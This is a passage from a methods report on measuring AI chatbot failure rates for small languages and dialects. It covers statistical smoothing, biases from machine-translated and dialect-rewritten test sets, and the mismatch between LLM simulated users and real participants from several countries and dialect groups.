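Another remedy is to change what the model assumes about group effects. The usual bell curve makes extreme effects almost impossible, and γ is the same for every group with the same sampling variance, however far its result is from the prediction. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, use a distribution that expects most effects to be near zero but allows a few very large ones. It shrinks ordinary groups strongly and leaves extreme ones almost alone. For a result far from the prediction, the pull is approximately

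2 × sampling variance / (direct estimate − prediction)

With 12 failures in 20 answers and a prediction of 14%, this lowers the estimate by about 5 percentage points, from 60% to about 55%. The usual model would lower it by 36 points, to 24%.

In Bhadra and Polson's simulation of 49 areas, six of them exceptional, the horseshoe method's mean squared error was 42% of the direct estimate's, compared with 66% for the usual model. The horseshoe did worse than the usual model when effects varied smoothly between neighbouring areas (35% against 31%) and when they followed a bell curve (43% against 38%), and in both cases its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 87% of the time. It had no advantage when the exceptional effects were no larger than the sampling noise, which limits its use for small groups. With 6 failures in 20 answers, the direct estimate is only 1.6 standard errors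 above the prediction, and no choice of distribution makes it possible to determine from those data whether the group is exceptional or the extra failures are due to chance.

The method may be more useful for deciding where to collect more data. In 200 simulated datasets, Bhadra and Polson ranked areas by how little the method shrank their estimates. A randomly chosen exceptional area ranked above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 95% of the time. An evaluator could use such a ranking to choose which languages to test again with new speakers.

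Evaluators can also publish the direct and smoothed estimates together, with the number of answers and the value of γ. For the language with 6 failures in 20, they would report a direct estimate of 30% (15% to 52%) and a smoothed estimate of 18% (8% to 28%), and state that three quarters of the smoothed figure comes from the regression. This is better than publishing nothing. The US school test on which Yavuz and Kaplan based their simulation reports no average for a group with fewer than 62 students, so in some years it had none for American Indian and Alaska Native students in more than 40 states.

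Which figure to act on depends on the decision. The smoothed estimates are a reasonable basis for an overview of many languages or for dividing a budget between them, but a poor one for declaring a single small language safe, because a low figure may reflect the other languages more than that one. For that decision, the direct interval shows how much evidence there is from the language itself, and a wide interval is a reason to grade more answers.

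### Groups with no data

If a group has no graded answers, γ is zero and the estimate is the regression's prediction. In the example, that would be 14%, with an interval of about 2% to 26% if the model is right. The estimate depends on two assumptions: that the characteristics in the regression affect this group as they affect the others, and that its group effect is no more extreme than theirs. The group has no graded answers with which to test either assumption. Kawano and colleagues call it an open question when such estimates are reliable.

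An evaluator can partly test such an estimate by leaving out the data for a language that has plenty, predicting its failure rate from the other languages, and comparing the prediction with the direct estimate. Bhadra and Polson did a similar test with lip cancer rates in 56 Scottish districts. The usual model, which predicted a left-out district's rate from the share of its workers in farming, fishing and forestry, had a mean squared error of 0.67, modestly better than the 0.81 from using the overall average. A model that also used neighbouring districts had an error of 0.42.

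Related languages might serve as neighbours in an AI evaluation, but closely related languages can have very different amounts of text online. The check also covers only languages that have data. If evaluators have no data for a language because few speakers are online and few texts exist, the chatbot is likely to fail more often in that language than in those used for the check. The evaluator should therefore label any estimate for such a language as a prediction and leave the language out of any count of languages tested.

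## Translated tests and rewritten dialect

An evaluator who has no test questions in a language can get thousands within hours by machine-translating an English test. Software can also rewrite standard-language prompts in a dialect. Both methods produce a *synthetic proxy*, machine-made material that stands in for data from real people. Such tests are cheap, need no recruitment and give every group the same tasks, which a same-task comparison requires. However, the measured failure rate is right only if the machine-made text is about as hard for the system as what speakers write.

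Mistranslation can make questions harder or impossible to answer. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) reports that one question in a machine-translated Icelandic science test consisted of the word for "gases" repeated 399 times. A system can only guess the answer, so the question adds to its measured failures in Icelandic however well it handles the language.

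Translated text can also be too easy for a model. It often keeps the sentence structure of the English original, which a model trained mainly on English may handle more easily than a native speaker's own phrasing. Some translation mistakes also mislead people more than models. In the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test, the correct answer to one question is the country Turkey, but the translation uses the word for the bird. An Icelander would reject that option, while a model that connects the word with the English "turkey" might well choose it.

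Translations that follow the English wording can lower the measured failure rate, while garbled translations raise it. In an invented example, a chatbot fails on 30% of questions as speakers would write them, but on only 20% when a translation follows the English wording. If the translator also garbles 5% of the questions so badly that the chatbot fails on all of them, the measured failure rate is 5% + 95% × 20% = 24%, which is too low. If the translator garbles 20%, the measured rate is 36%, which is too high. At 12.5%, the two errors happen to cancel out, and the measured rate is the correct 30%.

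### The same questions translated by people and by a model

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open-weight decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to choose between fixed options and give a probability for each. The tests covered 17 kinds of task, with the same items in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower outside English on average, with losses from 1.6 points in Malay to 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. No single model's loss in Tamil was close to the 7.8-point average, because the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points and the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

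The average loss was 4.1 points on the items that people had translated or written, which made up about two thirds of the non-English items. It was 0.6 points on the items that Du and colleagues had translated with an LLM. Because the two sets covered different mixtures of tasks and languages, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. All 25 models answered 100 questions from each of two tests in English, in the published human translation, and in a new LLM translation.

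| Test | English | Human translation | LLM translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading), average of 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Hindi | 98.8% | 90.2% | 97.6% |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| XNLI (whether one sentence implies another), average of 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

Accuracy was higher on the LLM translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of them. In Tamil, the deficit on Belebele shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2, so an evaluator who had only the LLM translation would have reported less than half the deficit. The 23 results are not independent, because each test used the same 100 English questions for every language and one LLM did all the translating. But the largest differences are too big to be chance. For Belebele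 in Tamil, the 95% interval for the difference between translations runs from 4.8 to 13.7 points.

It is less clear which version is closer to what Tamil speakers write. Du and colleagues suggest that LLM translations are easier because they stay close to the English. Mistakes in the human translations would also make those versions harder. The bird in the Icelandic Belebele comes from a supposedly all-human translation, though Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that its translators used machine translation for at least some of the work. Researchers could test this by having Tamil speakers answer both versions. If they find the human translation just as easy, the extra difficulty is a real weakness of the models.

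Mixing human and LLM translations can also distort comparisons between languages. On safety tasks, accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili but by only 5 in Tamil. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the toxicity questions, which people translated into Swahili and an LLM translated into Tamil.

### A confidence threshold that does not carry over

Applications often act on a decision model's answer only if the model is confident enough, and pass other cases to a person or another system. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were correct. About 85% of English answers met this threshold. In Tamil, 80% of answers met the same threshold, but only 90% of those were correct, so the failure rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%.

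The threshold fails because confidence doesn't fall as much as accuracy. In Tamil, average confidence was 5.0 points lower than in English, while accuracy was 7.8 points lower. A developer can set a new threshold for Tamil using questions with known answers. Accepted answers were 93.4% accurate on average with 50 such questions and 94.8% with 500. But because the models separate right from wrong answers less well in Tamil, a threshold that restores 95% accuracy accepts only 60% of answers, and Tamil users would get fewer automatic answers.

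An LLM-translated test could hide this problem. On the human Tamil translation of Belebele, the models' average confidence was 3.9 points higher than their accuracy. On the LLM translation, the gap was only 0.6 points, so a developer who checked the threshold on that version might see no need to change it.

### When machine translation makes scores too low

*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite error in a test of instruction-following. It adapted an English test of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as using a given word at least ten times. For five languages, it compared a machine translation with a localised version, which also replaced foreign names and topics with local ones. In Yoruba, models followed every instruction in an average of 22.1% of localised prompts and 19.8% of machine-translated ones. The machine translation understated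 the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, by 7.1%. The differences were minimal in Arabic and Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline claim that machine translation understates accuracy by 7% to 22%.

Both findings can be true because the balance between the two errors depends on the translator, the language and the task. Zeng and colleagues started from Google Translate, while Du and colleagues used an LLM and did not include Yoruba. The models Du and colleagues tested only had to recognise the right option, which is often possible even if the wording is clumsy. In an instruction-following test, a small translation error can make success impossible. If the prompt uses one Yoruba word for "sneaker" and the checking program looks for another, a correct answer counts as a failure. An instruction to write in capital letters makes no sense in Chinese, which has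 none.

Du and colleagues compared two translations of the same question, whereas Zeng and colleagues also changed the subject matter, so part of the Yoruba difference may come from easier or more familiar topics. Even in Du and colleagues' data, machine translation doesn't always make tests easier. On items that the makers of the original tests had machine-translated, the average loss was 5.3 points, more than on human translations, though the mixture of tasks was again different.

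The audit of Icelandic tests shows how common translation errors can be. Three linguists labelled random samples from 12 tests, marking each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. None of them judged any of the 250 items from HellaSwag, a machine-translated commonsense test, to be valid. In a machine-translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, fewer than 10% of items were valid, although that sample had only 28 items. The linguists found no severely flawed items in a human-translated and localised version of WinoGrande.

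The system used to translate a test is a poor guide to the translation's quality. The Icelandic company Miðeind and EuroEval, a project that covers many European languages, use different translations of the science test ARC, both made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The linguists judged 55% of items valid and 7% severely flawed in Miðeind's version, compared with 20% and 37% in EuroEval's.

The linguists often knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter, and they agreed poorly on some of the worst tests. They did not measure how the flaws affect scores. A model may still answer a badly worded question correctly, so a test in which 37% of items are severely flawed does not necessarily overstate the failure rate by 37 points.

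### A false gain from fine-tuning

Translation can also favour one system over another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and tested them on school mathematics problems. People had translated 250 of the problems, and an LLM had translated another 1,095. The original Qwen model solved 95.6% of the human-translated problems and 90.7% of the machine-translated ones. One fine-tuned version solved 94.0% of the human-translated problems and 95.1% of the machine-translated ones.

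The two sets contained different problems, but a difference in difficulty can't explain why the original model did worse on the machine-translated set while the fine-tuned model did slightly better. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the machine translations and the fine-tuning data came from the same family of commercial models. Fine-tuning probably accustomed the model to that family's style of Greek. The fine-tuned model seemed to beat the original by about 3.3 points over all 1,345 problems (94.9% to 91.6%), but it was 1.6 points worse on the human-translated ones.

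Neither figure is strong evidence of whether fine-tuning helps in general, because retraining a model with a different random seed could move its average score in mathematics, commonsense and logic by 7.7 points. The reversal matters because the fine-tuned model had an advantage on questions it had never seen, so a search for leaked test questions would not have revealed the problem. An LLM judge that prefers translated-sounding text could increase such an advantage when it grades longer answers.

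The same study found an error in its scoring program. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred. The program read such numbers the English way and marked five correct answers as wrong. The error changed the score by less than half a point, but it penalised only answers that followed Greek conventions, and no test in English would have exposed it.

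### School subjects and local facts

Even a perfect translation of an English test still consists of questions that English speakers thought of. One item in the Icelandic science test, for example, is about the causes of low rainfall in Nevada. A translated test can at best estimate a same-task failure rate, and it may provide little information about failures on questions that people ask about their own country.

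In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied how well a translated test can replace one originally written in the target language. They ran 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU and on native tests in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. One of the native tests was a set of 1,614 Estonian school exam questions from Lillepalu and Alumäe's *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025).

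Thellmann and colleagues first compared the models' rankings on the two kinds of test using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. But large models tend to do well on every test, so similar rankings don't prove that the translated test adds anything. They therefore predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele in the same language, then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction. The third column of the table gives the additional share of the variation in native scores that the translated score explained.

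| Native test | Kendall's τ | Additional variation explained | Evidence that translated MMLU adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 points | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exams | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship exams | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
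| Second set of Estonian exams (224 questions) | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 | Not significant |

A τ of 0.89 means the two tests put about 19 of every 20 pairs of models in the same order, and a τ of 0.51 means about three in four. Agreement was highest for exams whose subjects overlap with MMLU. For the Estonian school exams, the translated score explained little additional variation because model size and reading ability already accounted for 95% of it.

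The result for facts about Sweden suggests that a translated test is a poor guide to local knowledge. But the Swedish facts test was also the only one in which models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, which could explain some of the difference. Translated MMLU still added information about scores on the Norwegian quiz, which has many questions about Norwegian culture and geography, so local content alone doesn't make a translated test useless.

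Other evidence favours tests written or adapted for the language. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite research in which scores on localised tests had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgements, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated ones. For Korean, the correlations were 0.94 for localised tests and 0.86 for translated ones. These figures concern the relative performance of models. A translated test that understated every model's failure rate by ten points could still rank the models perfectly. A high correlation therefore helps a developer choose a model but doesn't establish how often that model fails Estonians.

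### Rewriting standard text as dialect

Software can turn standard text into dialect in two main ways. A rule-based program analyses the grammar of each sentence and applies changes from a list, for example turning "Sarah and I" into "Sarah and meself". Many such programs take their rules from eWAVE, a database in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English and rated how common each feature is in each variety. These ratings can be used to set how often the program applies each change. Alternatively, an LLM can rewrite the text, with or without such rules. Either way, the evaluator gets two versions of the same request and can test whether the dialect alone makes the system fail.

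*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found that using eWAVE directly produced exaggerated and often old-fashioned dialect. Native speakers, many of them linguists, assessed the rules and the resulting text. In one example, an earlier method that gave eWAVE rules to an LLM had an Irish user ask, "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat and accessible?" Irish reviewers called "thou" archaic. The method also kept the American linen closet, which the reviewed version calls a "hot press". eWAVE covers grammar but not vocabulary or spelling, and the reviewers' ratings of how common each feature is matched the database for only 34% of features.

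When Oh and colleagues asked LLMs to change a text's grammar to match another variety of English, the models tended to slip back into standard American English. They also confused varieties, for example by replacing "eggplant", the word Australians use, with the British "aubergine" in Australian text. An evaluator will probably underestimate the failure rate if the rewritten text slips back into the standard language, and overestimate it if the dialect is exaggerated.

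In Oh and colleagues' own method, an LLM applies rules checked by native speakers, making grammatical changes one at a time. Reviewers found its text more natural than that of earlier methods in 98.8% of comparisons, but this doesn't show that it could pass for real writing. There is some evidence that the method captures real features of dialect. After fine-tuning on the rewritten conversations, a small model correctly identified the variety of English in 58.3% of texts from a collection of real writing and speech, up from 38.9%. However, the researchers built every conversation around a word that differs between varieties, so their text probably contains more dialect vocabulary than ordinary requests do.

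Rewriting a request in dialect also leaves its content unchanged, so it can't show what dialect speakers ask about. It also can't show how they would reply to an unhelpful answer, which researchers can study with simulated users.

### Scoring dialect with the words used to make it

An evaluator might check rewritten text by counting its dialect features. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, shows why this can be misleading. Han fine-tuned models to write five regional dialects of Korean, using either real dialect sentences or standard sentences into which a program had inserted regional words and endings. The measure of success was *recovery*, the share of the improvement from real data that synthetic data also achieved:

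recovery = (score with synthetic data − score before training) / (score with real data − score before training)

Synthetic data appeared to achieve 92.3% of the improvement from real data on a score that counted regional markers in the model's output. On a related score, for matching the right region, the figure was 119.3%, which would mean synthetic data worked better than real data. But the rewriting program could draw on a list that included every marker the scoring program looked for. When Han instead measured how similar the output was to sentences from dialect speakers, the figure was 72.4%.

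To test this explanation, Han set aside 20% of the markers and scored models only on those. A model whose training data could contain these markers had a recovery of 91.8%. A second model had the same amount of training data, but the rewriting program was not allowed to insert these markers into it, and its recovery was 8.1%. On three measures that did not depend on the marker list, including similarity to real dialect sentences, the second model did no worse than the first.

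The 8.1% doesn't measure realism either, because the marker score mostly records whether a model has seen particular words. Han did not ask Korean speakers to judge the output, so the study doesn't show how natural any of it sounds. An evaluator whose software inserts "meself" into a prompt and then counts it as a sign of Irish English has confirmed only that the insertion worked.

### Romanised and mixed-language writing

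Translation software normally produces text in a single language and its standard script. A translated test therefore leaves out romanised writing (in Latin letters) and mixed-language writing unless the evaluator adds them.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available moderation systems in 11 languages. The systems ranged from a list of keywords to two multilingual guard models, which are language models that screen messages for harm. The test cases included harmful and harmless messages with similar wording, such as two messages containing the same swear word, used to attack a group in one and only for emphasis in the other. The systems were worse than individual native speakers at telling such messages apart in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

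More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, meaning that they rated a harmful message as riskier than a harmless one only about half the time. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew as systems improved. One likely reason is that developers of guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data for training, which would contain little romanised text.

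Comparing only false alarms can hide such a weakness. A system that never flags anything in romanised Hindi has no false alarms there, so it would seem to treat these users best. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system reads worst can look the most fairly treated in this way. Mixed-language writing is even harder to assess, because most safety tests contain none. An evaluator could have an LLM convert an existing test into romanised or mixed text, but the result would be another synthetic proxy. The LLM might spell words more consistently than people do, or switch languages in different places.

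### The minimum check

Before reporting a result from a translated or rewritten test as a group's failure rate, an evaluator should, at a minimum, have native speakers read a random sample of the items and should compare the system's performance on machine-made and speaker-written versions of the same requests.

The readers should answer each question themselves, check the official answer and say whether anyone would word the question that way. If they find no serious fault in 60 randomly chosen items, the rule of three puts the share of seriously faulty items at no more than about 5%. They should also run a few correct answers, written with local number formats and spellings, through the scoring program to check that it accepts them.

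For the comparison, speakers should write each request from a description of what the person wants, because they may copy the structure of any English sentence they see. They should use the script and mix of languages they normally use. In an invented example, speakers write their own versions of 250 randomly chosen requests from a translated test. The chatbot fails on 50 of the speakers' versions (20%) and 35 of the translations (14%). It fails on both versions of 30 requests, on only the speaker's version of 20, and on only the translation of 5. The translated test therefore understates the failure rate by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±3.8 points.

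The evaluator can then correct the full test's result the same way prediction-powered inference corrects an LLM judge. If the chatbot fails on 13% of another 2,000 translated requests, the corrected failure rate is 13% + 6% = 19%, with a margin of ±4.1 points. The 250 speaker-written requests alone would give 20% ± 5.0, so the 2,000 translations add only a little precision. These margins assume independent requests, so having 50 people write five each is better than having five people write 50 each.

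## Language models in the role of users

A translated test consists of fixed questions, but real users also reply to a chatbot's questions, correct its misunderstandings and decide when to give up. Testing such exchanges with people is slow, so many evaluators have a second language model play the user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gives typical instructions for this *simulated user*. The model receives a goal, the conversation so far and sometimes a *persona*, which can include demographic details and a description of the user's writing style. It writes the user's next message, which a program passes to the system under test. The program adds the system's reply to the conversation and prompts the model again, until the model sends a keyword that means the goal is satisfied.

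τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, works this way. In one of its retail tasks, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent can look up and change orders in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and its messages contain all the information the customer had to ask for.

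Simulated users are cheap and can write in any language the model knows. But testing with them gives the right failure rate for a group only if the system fails as often with them as with the group's members.

### The same tasks with people in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the user. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes (zero to five) and chose three from each level. Each participant then chatted in English with the same GPT-4o agent about four of these 18 tasks, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones.

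The researchers recruited about 40 people per group, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) aged 55 or over. Most participants came from Prolific. In Nigeria, where Prolific has few members, the researchers used snowball sampling, which is biased towards well-connected people.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Mismatch with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
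| Aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| Aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| Aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The mismatch is the average distance between the success rates with people and with simulated users, calculated level by level:

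mismatch = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. For example, the agent never succeeded with simulated users on the hardest tasks, but it succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time. On the tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with Americans 39.0% of the time.

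Over all 18 tasks in this study, the failure rate was 50.0% with simulated users, 49.4% with speakers of Standard American English, and 60.6% with AAVE speakers. A developer who relied on the simulation would have estimated the failure rate almost exactly for speakers of Standard American English but underestimated it by 10.6 percentage points for AAVE speakers.

The difference between the two dialect groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest AAVE group was small. Differences between countries were not significant, but with about 160 conversations per country, the study would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 15 points.

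The measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four different models as the user. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the simulator can therefore move the measured failure rate by almost 9 points, nearly as much as the gap between the dialect groups.

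### Politeness and the causes of failure

The simulated users were unusually polite. Words such as "please" and "sorry" appeared in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% of people's, and they asked questions about twice as often (18.8% versus 9.8%). But politeness can't fully explain why the simulation fitted AAVE speakers worse, because AAVE speakers were about as polite as speakers of Standard American English (19.7% and 19.1% of messages) and wrote messages of about the same length. The groups differed most clearly in how often the agent took the right kind of action with a wrong detail, which happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, 32.2% of those with simulated users and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English.

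The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who had caused each failure.

| Failed conversations with | Agent at fault | User at fault | Both at fault | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| People | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

The samples are small, so the differences in the shares for agents and users have margins of error of about ±20 points and are only just distinguishable from chance. Still, they suggest that a developer who studies only simulated conversations will spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on misunderstandings with customers.

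Some of the failures τ-bench counted in the table may also be due to mistakes by participants, who were acting out somebody else's shopping problem from written instructions. If a participant overlooked the condition about the keyboard, the agent could do everything the participant asked and still fail the task. Some of the gap between the dialect groups may therefore come from how people read the instructions, which would matter much less if they were shopping for themselves. The researchers did not break down the causes of failure by group, so the size of this effect is unknown.

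### How much of the mismatch is real

Part of the mismatch comes from how the researchers set the difficulty levels. Five runs are a poor measure of a task's difficulty. If the agent would succeed on a task 20% of the time in the long run, there is a 33% chance that all five runs fail and the task lands in the lowest level. In new runs, the agent's average success rate would be above 0% on tasks in the lowest level and below 100% on tasks in the highest, an effect called regression to the mean.

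Suppose the tasks' long-run success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Tasks in the lowest level would then have an average long-run rate of 14%, and those in the highest 86%. Even if people behaved exactly like simulated users, the mismatch would be about 9 points, and chance variation between tasks and conversations would raise it to roughly 12. The mismatch of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English may therefore be mostly an artefact.

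Regression to the mean does not explain why the mismatch was larger for AAVE speakers. Both groups worked on the same tasks, and the researchers compared both with the same simulated runs, so the difference must come from the conversations with people. But all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white, so the study can't separate dialect from race or from anything else that differs between these groups. Participants also reported their own main dialect, and people who say they mostly speak AAVE may not write it to a shop's chatbot. The agent was GPT-4o, an old model, and a current one might show a smaller gap.

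The same noise affects a follow-up experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated users to limit polite phrases. The mismatch fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 points for Standard American English speakers. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The researchers took this as evidence that small changes to the instructions matter, but if long-run success rates are evenly spread, repeating the five runs with unchanged instructions would also move about 11 tasks.

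Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and a steadier measure of difficulty, the average success rate across many simulators. They had 451 people in the United States play the user in 165 retail and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 models playing the same role. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them, so testing with that model instead of people would have given a failure rate of 22.2% rather than 36.4%.

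The simulated users probably made the tasks easier by giving complete information early. One person identified himself to the agent as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished the same task in three turns. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gave a phone number before the agent asked for it, which removed a step the task was meant to test.

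Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared batches of human participants with one another and found a mismatch of 8.1 points. The mismatch with people was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1, so the best simulators came close to the difference between two samples of people. Those samples were mostly native English speakers, and the study gives no results by group. The researchers also kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-play. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If a judge is more likely to reject unusual writing, this kind of filter could remove speakers of small dialects from the comparison.

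The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring, judging the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. A simulation could therefore reproduce τ-bench's failure rate exactly and still be wrong about how often customers leave without what they wanted.

### Whether a persona makes the simulation fit

Seshadri and colleagues did not give their simulated users a dialect persona, and a suitable one might have done better. They did try simple country personas, each with a local first name and a large city. The success rate was 55.6% with the Indian persona, 51.1% with the Kenyan and 47.8% with the Nigerian, each higher than with real participants from that country. The mismatch fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 points for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. The researchers saw no obvious differences in the language the personas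 used.

Describing behaviour instead of identity did not work well either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and become frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the mismatch in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

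Much more detailed personas also simulate individuals poorly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants from the PRISM collection, in 52 countries, to talk to four chatbots and rank them. GPT-4o then played each participant, based on their demographic details and their own description of their values. The simulation ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as the participants did, but its agreement with individual participants' rankings was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.22 when GPT-4o ranked the participants' real conversations instead of holding its own. By comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings agreed at 0.57.

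Agreement was low partly because the simulated users favoured whichever chatbot came first in their instructions, putting it top 44.9% of the time. They also resembled one another much more than the participants did, and they often repeated details of their profiles word for word. They preferred general debates such as remote work, while only real participants raised subjects such as abortion and immigration to the UK. Such a simulation can't show how often a chatbot fails on a group's own tasks, because it leaves out some of those tasks.

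A model can only play a user who writes in a dialect if it can write that dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models and found that they generally used the dialect's grammatical features too rarely and added stereotyped content. Better prompting can help. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues gave models suitable instructions and examples, and Black Americans rated the resulting text about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech. But text that sounds authentic can still be easier for a chatbot than real messages, for instance because it has no typos or leaves nothing out.

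*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) describes personas by measurable habits, such as how often a user hedges, asks questions or writes in capital letters. For most of the ten models tested, this made the personas easier to tell apart than describing them with adjectives did, though it did not always make them sound natural. The eight personas were invented types, such as an anxious customer and a frustrated one. To build a persona for speakers of a particular dialect, an evaluator would have to measure these habits in messages from real speakers.

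Simulated users can also be built from real conversations. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a simulated customer based on a log of one person's conversation. The simulation ended with the same incorrect item exchange as the original, while a simulated user without a persona got the correct item. This is a single case, but it suggests that logs contain information about failures that a demographic label lacks. Few such logs exist for the groups in this report.

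### Evidence that models can represent a group

Researchers disagree about how well language models represent particular groups of people. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers that appeared before December 2024. Of these, 29% concluded that models were representative, 34% that they were partly representative and 32% that they were not. The remaining 5% reached no conclusion.

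The favourable papers tended to report less about demographic groups. Thirty percent gave no results by group, compared with 10% of the unfavourable papers. Of the favourable papers that dealt with race, 47% did not name the racial groups they studied, compared with 9% of the unfavourable ones. Over a third of all papers defined no target population, and these were the most likely to be favourable (45%). The nine papers that tried to cover the whole world were the least likely (11%).

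Among papers that prompted a model with a persona, the review counted 24% as favourable, compared with 63% of those that fine-tuned a model. Such shares do not measure how accurate the models were, because the review counts a paper as favourable if it reduced a model's bias, and it includes papers about advising a group as well as imitating one. The review does show that a claim of representativeness often gives little information about small groups.

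In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked 39 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The order and labels of the answer options strongly influenced the models' choices, and a simple classifier could tell the models' answers from people's almost perfectly. From how varied each demographic group's answers were, the researchers could also predict which groups a model would seem to match, regardless of the model's training data. A good match can therefore be accidental, since random answers would also match a group whose answers are spread evenly over the options.

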